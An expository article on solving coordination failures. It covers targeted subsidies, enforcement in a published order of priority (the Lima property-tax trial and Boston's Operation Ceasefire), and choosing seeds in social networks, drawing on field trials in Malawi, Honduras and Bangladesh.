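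All this assumes that players have slightly different private information about payoffs. If the ten offices knew x exactly, each could reasonably expect any number of adopters, and the planner would have to make somebody willing to go first. When their estimates of x contain small errors, what each office can reasonably expect of the others depends on its own estimate. The offices must also consider it possible that x is above 4.5 or below −4.5, even if nobody thinks it likely, because the reasoning starts from those extremes. They must follow that reasoning, or learn to act as if they had. The planner also has to commit to the subsidies before learning x. Otherwise, players may treat the size of the subsidy as a clue to what the planner knows, which can bring back several equilibria.

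Since the planner doesn't know x either, paying too much can do harm. Suppose all players are identical and the new action is worth n + x to a player when n of the nine others adopt it. A subsidy of 4.5 makes them switch exactly when x is high enough that switching together is better than staying put. With a subsidy of 6, they also switch when x is up to 1.5 below that level, and the policy then moves them to the worse state. Heijmans's historical example is nuclear power. Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy favoured light-water reactors, which came to dominate the industry, although Heijmans cites evidence that two alternatives known at the time were better. A zero-cost guarantee for the wrong technology would have the same effect.

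### Whom to subsidise

When the planner cannot afford to make anyone switch unconditionally, it has to decide whose incentives to strengthen. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) studies a planner who wants a given chance of success at the lowest cost. Suppose two firms, A and B, have a joint project that succeeds only if both invest. Investing costs A 6 and B 9, and success is worth 8 to A and 12 to B, so each firm will invest only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will.

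In a global game, suppose firm A requires less favourable news than firm B before investing. When A's news is only just good enough, A thinks B probably hasn't seen enough to invest, whereas B, in the same position, thinks A probably has. The probabilities they assign to each other investing at these thresholds always add up to 100 percent. The firms need a total of 150 percent, so they don't invest. Subsidies have to lower the required total to 100 percent.

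| Scheme | Paid to A | Paid to B | Total | Confidence A needs | Confidence B needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subsidy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Make A willing to invest alone | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 75% |
| Subsidise only B, in part | 0 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 25% |
| Heijmans's formula, with x̃ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Sákovics and Steiner's rule | 4 | 0 | 4 | 25% | 75% |

A payment of 1 reduces the confidence A needs by one eighth but the confidence B needs by only one twelfth. Paying A, the firm with less to gain from success, is therefore cheapest. B has more to gain, so A's greater willingness to invest is enough to persuade B to invest.

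When there are many players, Sákovics and Steiner rank them by their influence on the project divided by their benefit from its success. Starting with the highest-ranked, the planner covers each player's full investment cost until the target is met, and pays the rest nothing. The best players to subsidize are therefore those who influence the project a lot but benefit little from its success. The low rents that malls charge department stores fit this rule, since the stores' sales per square foot are about the same in bigger malls as in smaller ones.

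A player's cost of investing doesn't affect the ranking, so there is no general reason to favour those who are already nearly willing to invest. The size of a group and the quality of its information don't affect the ranking either. Sákovics and Steiner apply their analysis to the debate over rescuing the car industry in the financial crisis. Supporters of a rescue pointed to the industry's effects on the rest of the economy, but car makers also depend heavily on the state of the economy, which makes them less suitable targets.

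Sákovics and Steiner recommend paying some players in full, while Heijmans recommends paying everyone in part. Heijmans attributes the difference to what players know, since in Sákovics and Steiner's model everyone knows that investing together is the better outcome but not how many investors the project needs. The two-firm example suggests that the planner's aim also matters. Heijmans requires both firms to switch at exactly the same level of x, which forces an even split of the required confidence. Sákovics and Steiner let the cut-offs differ slightly and choose the cheapest split.

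Neither subsidy protects a firm that invests alone. In the last row of the table, A would lose 2 if B stayed out, whereas a payment of 6 would cover its whole cost. The partial subsidies rely on players choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues, groups usually did so but sometimes didn't.

Ranking schemes also depend on how people reason, because players ranked later must trust those ranked earlier to respond to their payments. *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025) tested divide-and-conquer payments against subsidies that make the better equilibrium risk dominant. In theory, the cheapest schemes of each type cost the same and differ only in who gets the money. In the experiments, the risk-dominance subsidies either produced more coordination or achieved it at a lower cost.

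## Enforcing a rule in a known order of priority

A planner can also move a group with threats. Like a guarantee, a threat uses few resources if it works, because the planner never has to carry it out. But most authorities can punish only a few people at a time. Mark Kleiman, a crime policy researcher, compares two classrooms in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). In a quiet class, the teacher can focus on the one child who throws a spitball. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same children and teacher could end up in either situation.

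Suppose 100 taxpayers each owe 100, and the government only has enough staff to force ten of them to pay. It lets anyone settle early for 60, then collects the full 100 from ten of those who refused, chosen at random.

| Number refusing, including you | 1 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Your expected cost of refusing | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 20 | 10 |
| Your cost of settling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

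A lone refuser is certain to lose 100, so everyone settling is an equilibrium. If everyone refuses, each person expects to lose only 10, so everyone refusing is an equilibrium too. The tipping point is between 16 and 17 refusers, about a sixth of the group. A taxpayer therefore wants to settle only if at least 84 of the other 99 do, so a planner who starts with everyone refusing would have to control 84 people before the rest followed.

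Kleiman points out that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. If the government could collect from 61 people for one year, refusing would cost 61 even if everybody refused, so everyone would settle. The following year, ten collectors would be more than enough, provided people expected each other to keep settling.

### Announcing who comes first

The government can get the same result without the extra staff. It numbers the taxpayers from 1 to 100, publishes the list, and announces that it will collect from refusers in that order. The first ten are certain to lose 100 if they refuse, whatever the others do, so they settle. Its full capacity is then available for numbers 11 to 20, who settle for the same reason, and so on down the list. The government receives 6,000, compared with 1,000 if everyone refuses, and does not have to force anyone to pay.

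Every taxpayer had a threshold of 84 under the random draw, but with the list the first ten have a threshold of zero. Number 11 will settle if one person higher on the list does, number 12 if two do, and number 100 if 90 do. The top ten therefore start the chain, as the people offered the highest payments do in a ranking scheme. In theory, the capacity to collect from one taxpayer would be enough, but the chain would then have a hundred steps instead of ten.

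Kleiman and Beau Kilmer studied a staged version in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). The authority concentrates on some offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. In their simulations, tipping a group this way took less punishment than random enforcement did, especially when warnings came first. In an earlier report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), Kleiman stressed that the authority must tell people about the threat directly, since they may not notice even a large change in their risk.

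### Working down the list in batches

With a published list, the person ranked 100th has to trust that nine batches of people will each work out what the batch before them will do, but laboratory subjects rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead. Some taxpayers also can't pay, and each of them uses up enforcement capacity. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) proposes a method for dealing with both problems, called prioritized iterative enforcement.

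The government threatens only as many people as it can collect from. When some of them pay, it uses the freed capacity to threaten the next people on the list. Anyone under threat can see that the government will certainly collect if they refuse, so they don't have to predict what others will do. If one taxpayer in ten can't pay, a government with the capacity for ten collections can get through all 100 taxpayers. If one in five can't pay, it runs out of capacity after 50.

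The order therefore matters, and Kapon and colleagues rank taxpayers by the score

zᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)Dᵢ / (qᵢλᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the debt, qᵢ is the chance that the person can't or won't pay, and λᵢ is the capacity needed to collect from them. If λ is 1 for everyone, a person who owes 100 and has a 10 percent chance of not paying scores 900. A person who owes 200 and has a 40 percent chance of not paying scores only 300. Kapon and colleagues prove that in a large population the method raises almost as much as any scheme could in equilibrium. The proof requires only that taxpayers avoid choices whose best possible result is worse than the worst result of an alternative.

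### The trial in Lima

From April to September 2021, the researchers tested the method in Jesús María, a relatively affluent district of Lima. The trial covered 13,432 taxpayers who had missed the first-quarter deadline for property taxes and service charges. Enforcement was limited by garnishment, in which the municipality takes the money from a debtor's bank account. Staff could order only about 400 garnishments a month, but they could send thousands of the notifications and legal writs that have to come first.

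A random half of the taxpayers went through the usual process. Staff notified debtors in bulk, sent writs to most of them, and later garnished some accounts, favouring the larger debts but announcing no order. For the other half, staff updated three priority groups every week:

- **Group 1** held the 400 highest-ranked people who had not yet paid more than half of their debt. Their letter gave a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which garnishment would follow.
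- **Group 2** held the next 400. Their deadline was twelve weeks away, and the letter warned that they could move to group 1 at any time.
- **Group 3** held everyone else. Their letter gave no deadline, only a warning that they could move up to group 2.

Only people in group 1 received formal notifications and writs. In June the researchers enlarged the group to 600 people because staff were using much less than their capacity. Staff had a budget of 1,000 garnishments for each half of the trial and used little more than half of it each time.

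| Taxpayers who received | Priority groups | Usual process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A notification | 1,573 | 4,314 |
| A writ | 1,306 | 3,620 |
| A garnishment | 533 | 531 |

After five months, revenue was 9.2 percent higher under the priority groups. A few large payments can distort such a total, so Kapon and colleagues also made an estimate based on whether people paid instead of how much. That estimate was an increase of 7.5 percent, with a plausible range of 3.9 to 10.5 percent.

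Staff filled half of the first group 1 at random from lower-ranked taxpayers, which allowed a fair comparison with similar people under the usual process. The threatened group paid faster even in the first few weeks, before staff had taken any action against them, so the threats themselves had an effect. Staff then carried out nearly all of the threats, garnishing 353 of the 371 people who missed the group 1 deadline for first-quarter debt, although they acted 19 days late on average. Under the usual process, only 31 percent of comparable unpaid writs led to garnishment.

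The comparison probably understates what the method could do, because the method took less work and the staff it freed helped send writs to the other half. But people in group 1 received a threat and also got their writs sooner, and Kapon and colleagues attribute only about two-thirds of the effect to the priority itself. The trial also took place in a single, unusually cooperative municipality.

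### Strong threats to a few, or weaker threats to many

In the model, small groups and short deadlines never do harm, because anyone who can pay does so at once. In Lima people took time to pay, which created a trade-off that isn't in the model. Suppose a city has fifty days and can collect from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people every ten days and all of them pay, 100 people pay in total. If it threatens 50 every ten days, the threat is less believable and perhaps only 60 percent pay, but that makes 150 people, and the city can still collect from the 20 in each group who don't.

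Short deadlines can also waste capacity. Suppose the city can make 100 collections in total, 60 percent of people can pay within ten days, and the rest need 25. With a 25-day deadline, the city can threaten 100 people twice, and all 200 pay. With a ten-day deadline, it uses 40 percent of its remaining capacity in every round on people who only needed more time, and about 140 pay.

Kapon and colleagues used the Lima data to simulate other policies. They assumed that people would respond to each letter as they had in the trial, as long as staff kept their promises.

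| Policy | Gain in revenue | Group 1 threats | Writs | Garnishments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As carried out, with garnishment after about nine weeks | 7.5% | 1,862 | 1,101 | 557 |
| As planned, with a strict six-week deadline | 1.8% | 1,101 | 699 | 536 |
| Eight-week deadline | 5.9% | 1,500 | 911 | 552 |
| Eight weeks, with as many writs as the usual process | 10.8% | 1,523 | 3,450 | 547 |
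| The same, ranking people only by debt | 12.3% | 1,451 | 3,450 | 595 |
| Policy the municipality adopted | 11.3% | 1,000 | 3,450 | 641 |

The delays in the trial were partly lucky, because the gain might have been close to zero if staff had kept strictly to the six-week deadline. More people would have missed the deadline, so the municipality could have threatened fewer people for the same number of garnishments.

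The municipality adopted a simpler policy. It ranks people by how much they owe, threatens 500 of them at the start and another 500 seven weeks later, and gives each group a seven-week deadline. It also still sends writs widely. The simulated gain is almost as large as with the best version, but this policy requires more garnishments, so some of the gain may come from tougher enforcement.

### What taxpayers made of the letters

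Group 2 tested whether people look ahead. If its members reasoned as the model assumes, they would expect group 1 to pay, see that their own turn was coming, and pay early. But the group 2 letter had little or no effect. The group 1 letter raised the chance of a payment in any given week by about 3.6 percentage points. The group 3 letter lowered it by about 0.65 percentage points, possibly because it told people that they were a low priority.

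Writs raised the weekly chance of payment by about 3.3 points, almost as much as the group 1 letter. This was also surprising, because most writs in the usual process had no consequences, and taxpayers who knew the odds would have taken them less seriously. Kapon and colleagues doubt that the taxpayers were making informed, rational calculations, so they did not base their simulations on a theory of how taxpayers decide.

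The chain in Lima therefore advanced because staff moved the threat from one batch to the next. There is no sign that people lower down worked out what those above them would do. Kapon and colleagues now recommend keeping the group 1 letter, dropping group 2, and sending everyone else a general reminder that doesn't reveal their low rank. They also suggest collecting from a few low-priority people, and think a good policy may need to keep taxpayers from learning the real odds too quickly. This approach is very different from publishing the list, and it could stop working if taxpayers share what they know with each other.

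### Operation Ceasefire

The best-known attempt to concentrate threats began in Boston in the mid-1990s. *Reducing Gun Violence*, a report by the programme's designers, traces the idea to an earlier operation on Wendover Street. Police and probation officers told a gang there that they would enforce every law against its members until the shooting stopped. They made arrests for trespassing and public drinking and seized unregistered cars. Eventually, gang members handed in their guns.

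The officials could run three or four such operations at once, too few to cover all the feuds in the city. They planned to start with two warring gangs. Once those were calm, the officials would warn their rivals that attacking either gang would bring the same treatment, and continue this way across a map of gang conflicts. Some officials hoped that if the violence stopped for long enough it would not return, as one would expect if peace were a second equilibrium.

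*Operation Ceasefire* (Chen 2021), an undergraduate thesis written with Sylvain Chassang, models a simpler rule. The police promise to direct their extra resources at the first gang killing after a given date. No gang wants to be first, so none kills. But if the police shift resources to the programme and then abandon it, there are more killings in the model than if they had never tried.

The evidence on whether such programmes work is mixed. *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?* (Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer, 2005) found that homicide fell faster in Boston than in comparable cities, but that Boston had too few homicides for a firm conclusion. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations of similar programmes and found an average crime reduction of 23 percent, and of 16 percent in the nine randomized trials. Anthony Braga,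 one of the review's authors, helped to lead the original Boston project.

Chen compared 62 American counties that had tried such programmes with other counties. A standard comparison showed a large fall in homicide. But counties tend to start these programmes when homicide is high and rising, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. When Chen matched each county with six others that had followed a similar path over the previous five years, the effect was no longer significant. This doesn't settle the matter, because the treated counties averaged almost a million people, so county figures could hide a change among a few gangs. Chen also found that places with good results in the first year usually had good results later, which is a reason to try the programme and drop it if the first year's results are poor.

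*Can Crime Be Deterred at Low Cost?* (2026) reported a randomized experiment in New York in which parole violations fell by 15 percent but future arrests did not fall notably. Even the favourable results are weak evidence about priority orders themselves, because the programmes combine threats with social services and community work. Braga and colleagues write that it is still unclear how the programmes prevent crime. The Lima trial is better evidence about priority orders because it held the number of garnishments almost constant.

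### The fairness of going first

In the example with 100 taxpayers, everyone pays 60, so being first on the list costs nothing extra. But a person's place on the list matters if they can't pay. In Lima, a debtor in group 1 who missed the deadline faced garnishment, a 10 percent penalty and about $35 in charges, while a similar debtor in group 3 might face none of these.

Kapon and colleagues favour ranking by debt because it is easy to explain and puts more of the burden on those who owe most. Their more accurate score uses past payments to predict who will pay and ranks likely payers higher, so a record of paying can move a person up the list for threats. People who understood this would have a reason to pay less reliably. Kapon and colleagues also suggest keeping separate lists for different groups of taxpayers if fairness requires treating the groups similarly.

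The stakes are higher in policing. The Nation's *How a Group Policing Model Is Criminalizing Whole Communities* objects that focusing on violent areas almost always means focusing on low-income communities of colour, and that cities have repeatedly used the most punitive parts of the model. *Channeling Police Discretion*, by contrast, argues that a well-run programme restrains officials from using their existing power arbitrarily, because it gives them a definite purpose. The designers of Ceasefire thought it fair because they told gangs the rules in advance. But on Wendover Street, officials put pressure on the whole gang, including members who may not have shot anyone.

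An authority can let people's conduct decide the order of enforcement, as in Chen's rule about the first killing, so that it doesn't have to name anyone in advance. Lemos and Stein (2010) analyse a rule that targets the worst violations. Violators cut back so as not to stand out, which leaves others exposed, and those others then cut back too. Anyone can avoid being the first target by behaving better, but violations too small to stand out may continue.

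## Seeding a practice in a network

A planner who cannot pay or punish people can still teach a few of them a new practice and hope that others copy it. The people taught first are called seeds. Health programmes, farm advisers and marketing campaigns often work this way, with a budget for a fixed number of seeds, so the planner has to choose whom to teach.

### Choosing a fixed number of seeds

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), which expands a 2003 conference paper, is the standard analysis. Let σ(A) be the expected final number of adopters if the planner starts with seed set A. Influence maximization means choosing k seeds to maximize σ(A).

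In Kempe and colleagues' main model, each player gives every neighbour a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. A player adopts the practice once the total weight of the neighbours who have adopted it reaches the player's threshold. Planners seldom know these thresholds, so Kempe and colleagues draw each one at random between 0 and 1. They also assume that adopters never abandon the practice.

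Suppose the planner doesn't know the ten offices' requirements and considers every whole number from 1 to 9 equally likely for each office. The offices then all look alike to the planner, so the expected result depends only on the number of seeds. The table compares this expected result with what the best seeds achieve under the offices' actual requirements.

| Number of seeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
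| Expected adopters, random requirements | 4.46 | 6.92 | 8.30 |
| Adopters, actual requirements and best seeds | 4 | 10 | 10 |

With random requirements, the first seed is worth 4.46 adopters, the second adds 2.46 and the third adds 1.38. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular. In symbols, if the set S is part of a larger set T, then for any further seed v,

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

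Kempe and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model. Drawing a random threshold has the same effect as having each player pick one neighbour at random to copy. For example, if three of an office's nine neighbours have adopted, the chance that its threshold is low enough for it to adopt is one third, which is also the chance that it picked one of those three. Once everyone has picked, a seed brings in every player whose chain of picks leads to it. An extra seed adds only the players whose chains don't already lead to another seed, so it adds fewer when there are more seeds.

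Finding the best k seeds is NP-hard even in this model, but diminishing returns make a simple method work well. The greedy algorithm first picks the seed that adds the most adopters, then the seed that adds the most to the first, and so on. At every step, adding all k seeds of the best set would be enough to reach the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is below 1/e, or about 37 percent. So the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63 percent of the optimum. In practice σ must be estimated by simulation, which lowers the guarantee, but more simulation can make the loss arbitrarily small.

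The method often does much better than its guarantee. The survey *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (2018) reports a test on a network of 10,748 people, where seeds chosen by the greedy method did 18 percent better than seeds chosen for having the most connections and 40 percent better than seeds chosen for being the most central.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the thresholds being random. Suppose a company with three managers, six clerks and a hundred customers can train two people in a new ordering system. Manager A works with clerks 1, 2 and 3, manager B with clerks 4, 5 and 6, and manager C with clerks 1, 2, 4 and 5. A clerk adopts the system as soon as one of their managers does, but a customer adopts it only when all six clerks have.

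The greedy algorithm starts with manager C, who brings in four clerks. It then adds A or B, who brings in one more. One clerk is still missing, so no customer adopts and the total is seven adopters. Training A and B instead brings in all six clerks and then all hundred customers, for a total of 108. The greedy result is less than 7 percent of the optimum, and the percentage would be even lower with more customers.

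Training B adds 4 adopters if nobody else has been trained but 104 if A has, so returns are not diminishing here. If each customer had a random threshold for the share of clerks who must adopt first, the greedy choice would produce about 90 adopters on average, or 84 percent of the optimum. Kempe and colleagues prove that with fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best unless P = NP.

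The ten offices have the same property under their actual requirements, because the second seed adds more adopters than the first. A planner looking for the smallest control set wants the fewest seeds that will bring in everyone, as in target set selection. In influence maximization, the planner has a fixed number of seeds and tries to get as many adopters as possible.

Adoption counted under the second question may not last. With one seed, influence maximization counts four adopting offices. But the seed needs at least five other adopters to keep the new system on its own, so if the planner stops controlling it, it goes back to the old system and the other three follow. With random thresholds, any office might also refuse to adopt until all the others have, so the planner would have to seed nine of the ten to be sure of reaching everyone.

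### One contact or several

The best place for the seeds depends on how many contacts it takes to persuade someone. If one contact is enough, as with news of a job opening, sociologists call the spread a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people need encouragement from several others, perhaps because the practice is demanding or looks risky. Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed this distinction in 2007.

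In a hypothetical network, a hundred households form a ring, each linked to the two nearest households on either side. The planner can seed the practice in two of them.

| Position of the two seeds | One contact is enough | Two contacts are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next door to each other | Everyone adopts in 25 rounds | Everyone adopts in 49 rounds |
| On opposite sides of the ring | Everyone adopts in 13 rounds | Nobody else adopts |

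Scattering seeds works better for a simple contagion, because seeds that are close together reach the same neighbours. It fails for a complex contagion, where a household adopts only if it knows more than one adopter, because no household knows two of the scattered seeds. Two seeds next door to each other share neighbours, who adopt and then help to persuade the next households along.

A link across the ring carries news to a distant neighbourhood, but provides only one of the two contacts a household there needs to adopt the practice. Centola and Macy therefore argued that complex contagions spread better through clustered networks, in which a person's contacts also know each other. In an online experiment that Centola published in 2010, about 54 percent of people in clustered networks joined a health forum, compared with 38 percent in random ones.

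Later work found that a small change in assumptions can undo this advantage. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) point out that the case for clustering relies on models in which nobody ever adopts below their threshold. If a household with only one adopting contact occasionally adopts anyway, a long link can start the practice in a new neighbourhood, where it then spreads locally.

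Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated a wide range of cases. Each contact with an adopter persuades a person with probability p₁ until the person has met a set number of adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ after that. Clustered links provide more reinforcement, while random links reach more people. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5 percent in only 22 percent of the cases. They had an advantage mainly when p₁ was close to 0 and p₂ close to 1, which is close to a fixed threshold. But these simulations compared networks and always started with seeds who knew each other, so they don't show that scattering the seeds is better.

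*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) measured reinforcement among real contacts in a mobile phone network of 48 million people. The researchers encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data, so that some people had one encouraged friend and others had two. The analysis covers about 2.5 million people. Within a week, having one friend who had used the coupon raised a person's chance of using it by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6. If the two friends had influenced the person independently, the increase would have been about 2.

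That is strong evidence of reinforcement, but it doesn't show that the phone company should choose pairs of seeds with friends in common. Suppose each seed has a 10 percent chance of using the coupon. A person who knows both seeds has an 18 percent chance of seeing exactly one of them use it and a 1 percent chance of seeing both do so, which raises the person's own chance by 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24 points. Two people who know one seed each gain 0.1 points each, or 0.2 in total, so clustering adds only 0.04 points. If the seeds were certain to use the coupon, the person who knows both would gain 6 points, and the two who know one each would gain 2 in total. In the trial, only 2.2 percent of the seeds' contacts knew both seeds. Lee and colleagues conclude that clustered seeds would be unlikely to beat random ones under such conditions.

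### Two farmers per village

A field trial of seeding tests a move between equilibria only if the practice is more beneficial when others have adopted it, and if adoption lasts after the planner stops supporting the seeds. If the practice is worth adopting regardless of what others do, the trial tests only diffusion, meaning how well the practice reaches people who would benefit from it.

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial run with Malawi's agriculture ministry in 200 villages. Government advisers trained two farmers per village in pit planting, a method of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used pits the year before. The method raised yields by about 44 percent among trained farmers who used it.

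The researchers asked households whom they consulted about farming and used the answers to map each village's network. They then assigned 50 villages at random to each of four ways of choosing the two farmers:

- **Advisers' choice:** the advisers picked two farmers as they normally would.
- **Two central farmers:** simulations picked the pair that would spread the method furthest if most farmers needed about two informed contacts.
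- **One central and one outlying farmer:** simulations picked the best pair if one informed contact was enough.
- **Geography:** simulations assumed that farmers needed two contacts and that people who lived near each other were in contact. The chosen farmers were usually near each other in the network but not well connected.

| How the pair was chosen | Villages where anyone else adopted, year 2 | Same, year 3 | Share of other farmers adopting, year 3 |
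| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers' choice | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two central farmers | 67% | 85% | 11.1% |
| One central, one outlying | 58% | 73% | 8.1% |
| Geography | 53% | 73% | 8.8% |

Two central farmers were clearly better than the advisers' choice at getting the practice started. Their lead over a pair with one central and one outlying farmer could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the last column. The year 3 figures cover only 141 villages.

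The overall pattern looks more like a complex contagion than a simple one. The simulations predicted that if one contact were enough, at least 85 percent of villages would have some adoption by year 2, whichever pair the advisers trained. The actual figures were much lower and depended on the pair. In the first year, 5.7 percent of farmers who knew neither trained farmer knew how to plant in pits. Farmers who knew both were 6.2 percentage points more likely to know how, while knowing only one made little difference. A year later, adoption was 3.9 points higher among farmers who knew both than among those who knew neither, and 1.2 points higher among those who knew one, but the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

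Beaman and colleagues use a model of learning with more than one equilibrium to explain why a farmer needs several contacts. Learning takes time, and asking questions can be embarrassing. When few neighbours know about the method, a farmer expects to learn too little to justify the trouble, so the village remains uninformed. Starting adoption in a village that would otherwise have had none is some evidence that the village escaped this trap. But the trial is mainly a test of diffusion, because pits raise a farmer's yield whether or not the neighbours dig them, and after three years only about one farmer in nine had adopted even in the best group of villages.

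### A few more random seeds

Mapping a network is expensive, and the planner could spend the money on more seeds instead. Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi argue that in many standard models, adding a few random seeds leads to more adoption than targeting central people. Almost everyone has some link to the rest of the network, so news that starts anywhere soon reaches well-connected people, who pass it on. Beaman and colleagues list three conditions for this result: one contact must be enough for a person to adopt, people must have plenty of time to do so, and they must talk often.

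In the ring of a hundred households, a simple contagion reaches everyone from any single seed, so targeting can only save time. If households adopt only after two of their contacts have, the practice spreads only if at least two seeds share a neighbour. Two random seeds have about an 8 percent chance of that, five have a 60 percent chance and eight have a 94 percent chance. Random seeding can work for a complex contagion too, but it takes about eight seeds instead of two well-chosen ones. Random seeding is still the better choice if training six more households costs less than mapping the network.

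In Malawi, about 18 percent of farmers reported talking to a given trained farmer about pit planting each year. Beaman and colleagues calculate that the conversations clearly caused by the training were alone frequent enough for a simple contagion to spread from random seeds. They also doubt that more time would have helped villages where nobody had adopted after three years. So the most likely reason targeting mattered is that farmers needed several contacts before adopting. However, every village had two trained farmers, so the trial didn't compare targeting with a larger number of random seeds.

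Targeting may also need much less information than a full map of the network. In further simulations, an adviser asked a few random farmers whom they talked to about farming and used the answers to choose whom to interview next and whom to train. With two interviews, adoption reached 73 percent of what the best targeting would achieve, and about seven interviews captured 84 to 90 percent of the gains from targeting.

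### Friends of random villagers

Another cheap method is to pick villagers at random, ask each to name their friends, and seed one of those friends. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the seeds tend to be better connected than the villagers who named them. The seeds are also more spread out than they would be if the best-connected people were chosen, because those people often know each other.

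In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) compared three ways of choosing seeds in rural Honduras. They gave water purification and multivitamin programmes to 5 percent of the people in each village, choosing random villagers, the villagers with the most social ties, or friends of random villagers. Seeding friends increased adoption of the multivitamins by about 12 percent compared with random seeding, but made no clear difference for water purification. Seeding the best-connected people did no better than random seeding for either programme.

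A much larger trial followed in 176 Honduran villages with 24,702 participants. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested a 22-month programme of home visits about maternal and child health. They varied the share of households visited from none to all, and chose the households either at random or from social contacts named by random households. They measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among all participants, including those who received no visits.

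The trial's main measure was the share of households a programme had to visit to get results statistically indistinguishable from visiting everyone. Seeding friends lowered that share for 34 of the 117 outcomes, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The trial had only 11 villages for most combinations of share and method, so statistically indistinguishable results could still have differed. The visits clearly affected the visited households themselves for only 33 of the outcomes. Seeding friends lowered the required share for 12 of those 33, by an average of 12.3 points. Among households that received no visits, the average advantage of seeding friends was only about 1.5 points, though it was larger in villages where few households received visits.

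The trial showed that health knowledge and practices can spread to friends of friends. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, but visiting a larger share of households helped practices spread more than it helped knowledge spread. This would be expected if people need several contacts before changing what they do.

Both Honduran trials tested the diffusion of practices that benefit a family whatever its neighbours do, such as taking vitamins and treating diarrhoea properly. Airoldi and Christakis took their final measurements shortly after the visits ended, so their results give little evidence of how long the changes last. Krishna and Christakis (2025) study that question in *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with ‘Social Boosting’*, using data on 3,910 people the programme had targeted in 110 of the villages. They present contact with other people as a "social booster"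 that can help someone retain what they have learned.

### School conflict and latrines

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow came closer to testing a change of equilibrium in a trial, published in 2016, that covered 56 American schools with 24,191 students. In randomly chosen schools, a programme encouraged a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict. Over the year, these schools had 30 percent fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict than the others. The effect was stronger where the group included more of the students who attracted the most attention from their peers.

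Whether a student tolerates bullying plausibly depends on what other students seem to tolerate, so such tolerance could have two stable levels. But the main result covers the year the programme ran. Evidence of a move to a new equilibrium would have to show that conflict stayed low after the programme ended.

In a 2015 paper, Raymond Guiteras, James Levinsohn and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak studied latrine ownership in 380 communities in rural Bangladesh. Information and community motivation alone had no clear effect. When the researchers subsidized latrines for most of the landless poor, ownership rose by 22 percentage points among households that received the subsidy and by 8.5 points among neighbours who did not.

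The effect on neighbours is evidence of strategic complementarity, which is necessary for a move between equilibria but can also exist when there is only one. A second equilibrium would be more likely if a small increase in the number of subsidies had led to a sudden jump in ownership, or if ownership had kept rising towards 100 percent on its own. The gains of 22 and 8.5 percentage points are not evidence of either pattern.

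### When people choose how much effort to make

So far, players have had to choose between adopting and not adopting. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2018), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study people who choose how much of something to do, such as how hard to study. The final version of the paper appeared in 2020. If player i makes an effort aᵢ, their payoff is

bᵢaᵢ − ½aᵢ² + βaᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ,

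where bᵢ is the player's own incentive to make an effort and gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link to player j. If β is positive, a neighbour's effort makes one's own more worthwhile, as when friends study together. If β is negative, it makes one's own effort *less* worthwhile. For example, a programmer has less reason to test a piece of code if a colleague has already tested it.

The planner can raise or lower each player's incentive. The cost of each change is the square of its size, so several small changes cost less than one large change of the same total size. Suppose two neighbours with a link of strength 1 each have an incentive of 1, and the planner's budget is enough to change each incentive by 0.3.

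| Total payoff of the two players | No change | Raise both incentives | Raise one, lower the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efforts reinforce each other (β = 0.5) | 4.00 | 6.76 | 4.04 |
| Efforts replace each other (β = −0.5) | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The planner should encourage both players when their efforts reinforce each other. If their efforts replace each other, encouraging both is partly self-defeating because each player cuts back when the other does more, so it is better to have one of them make most of the effort. But when the budget allows only changes smaller than 0.25, raising both incentives is still better.

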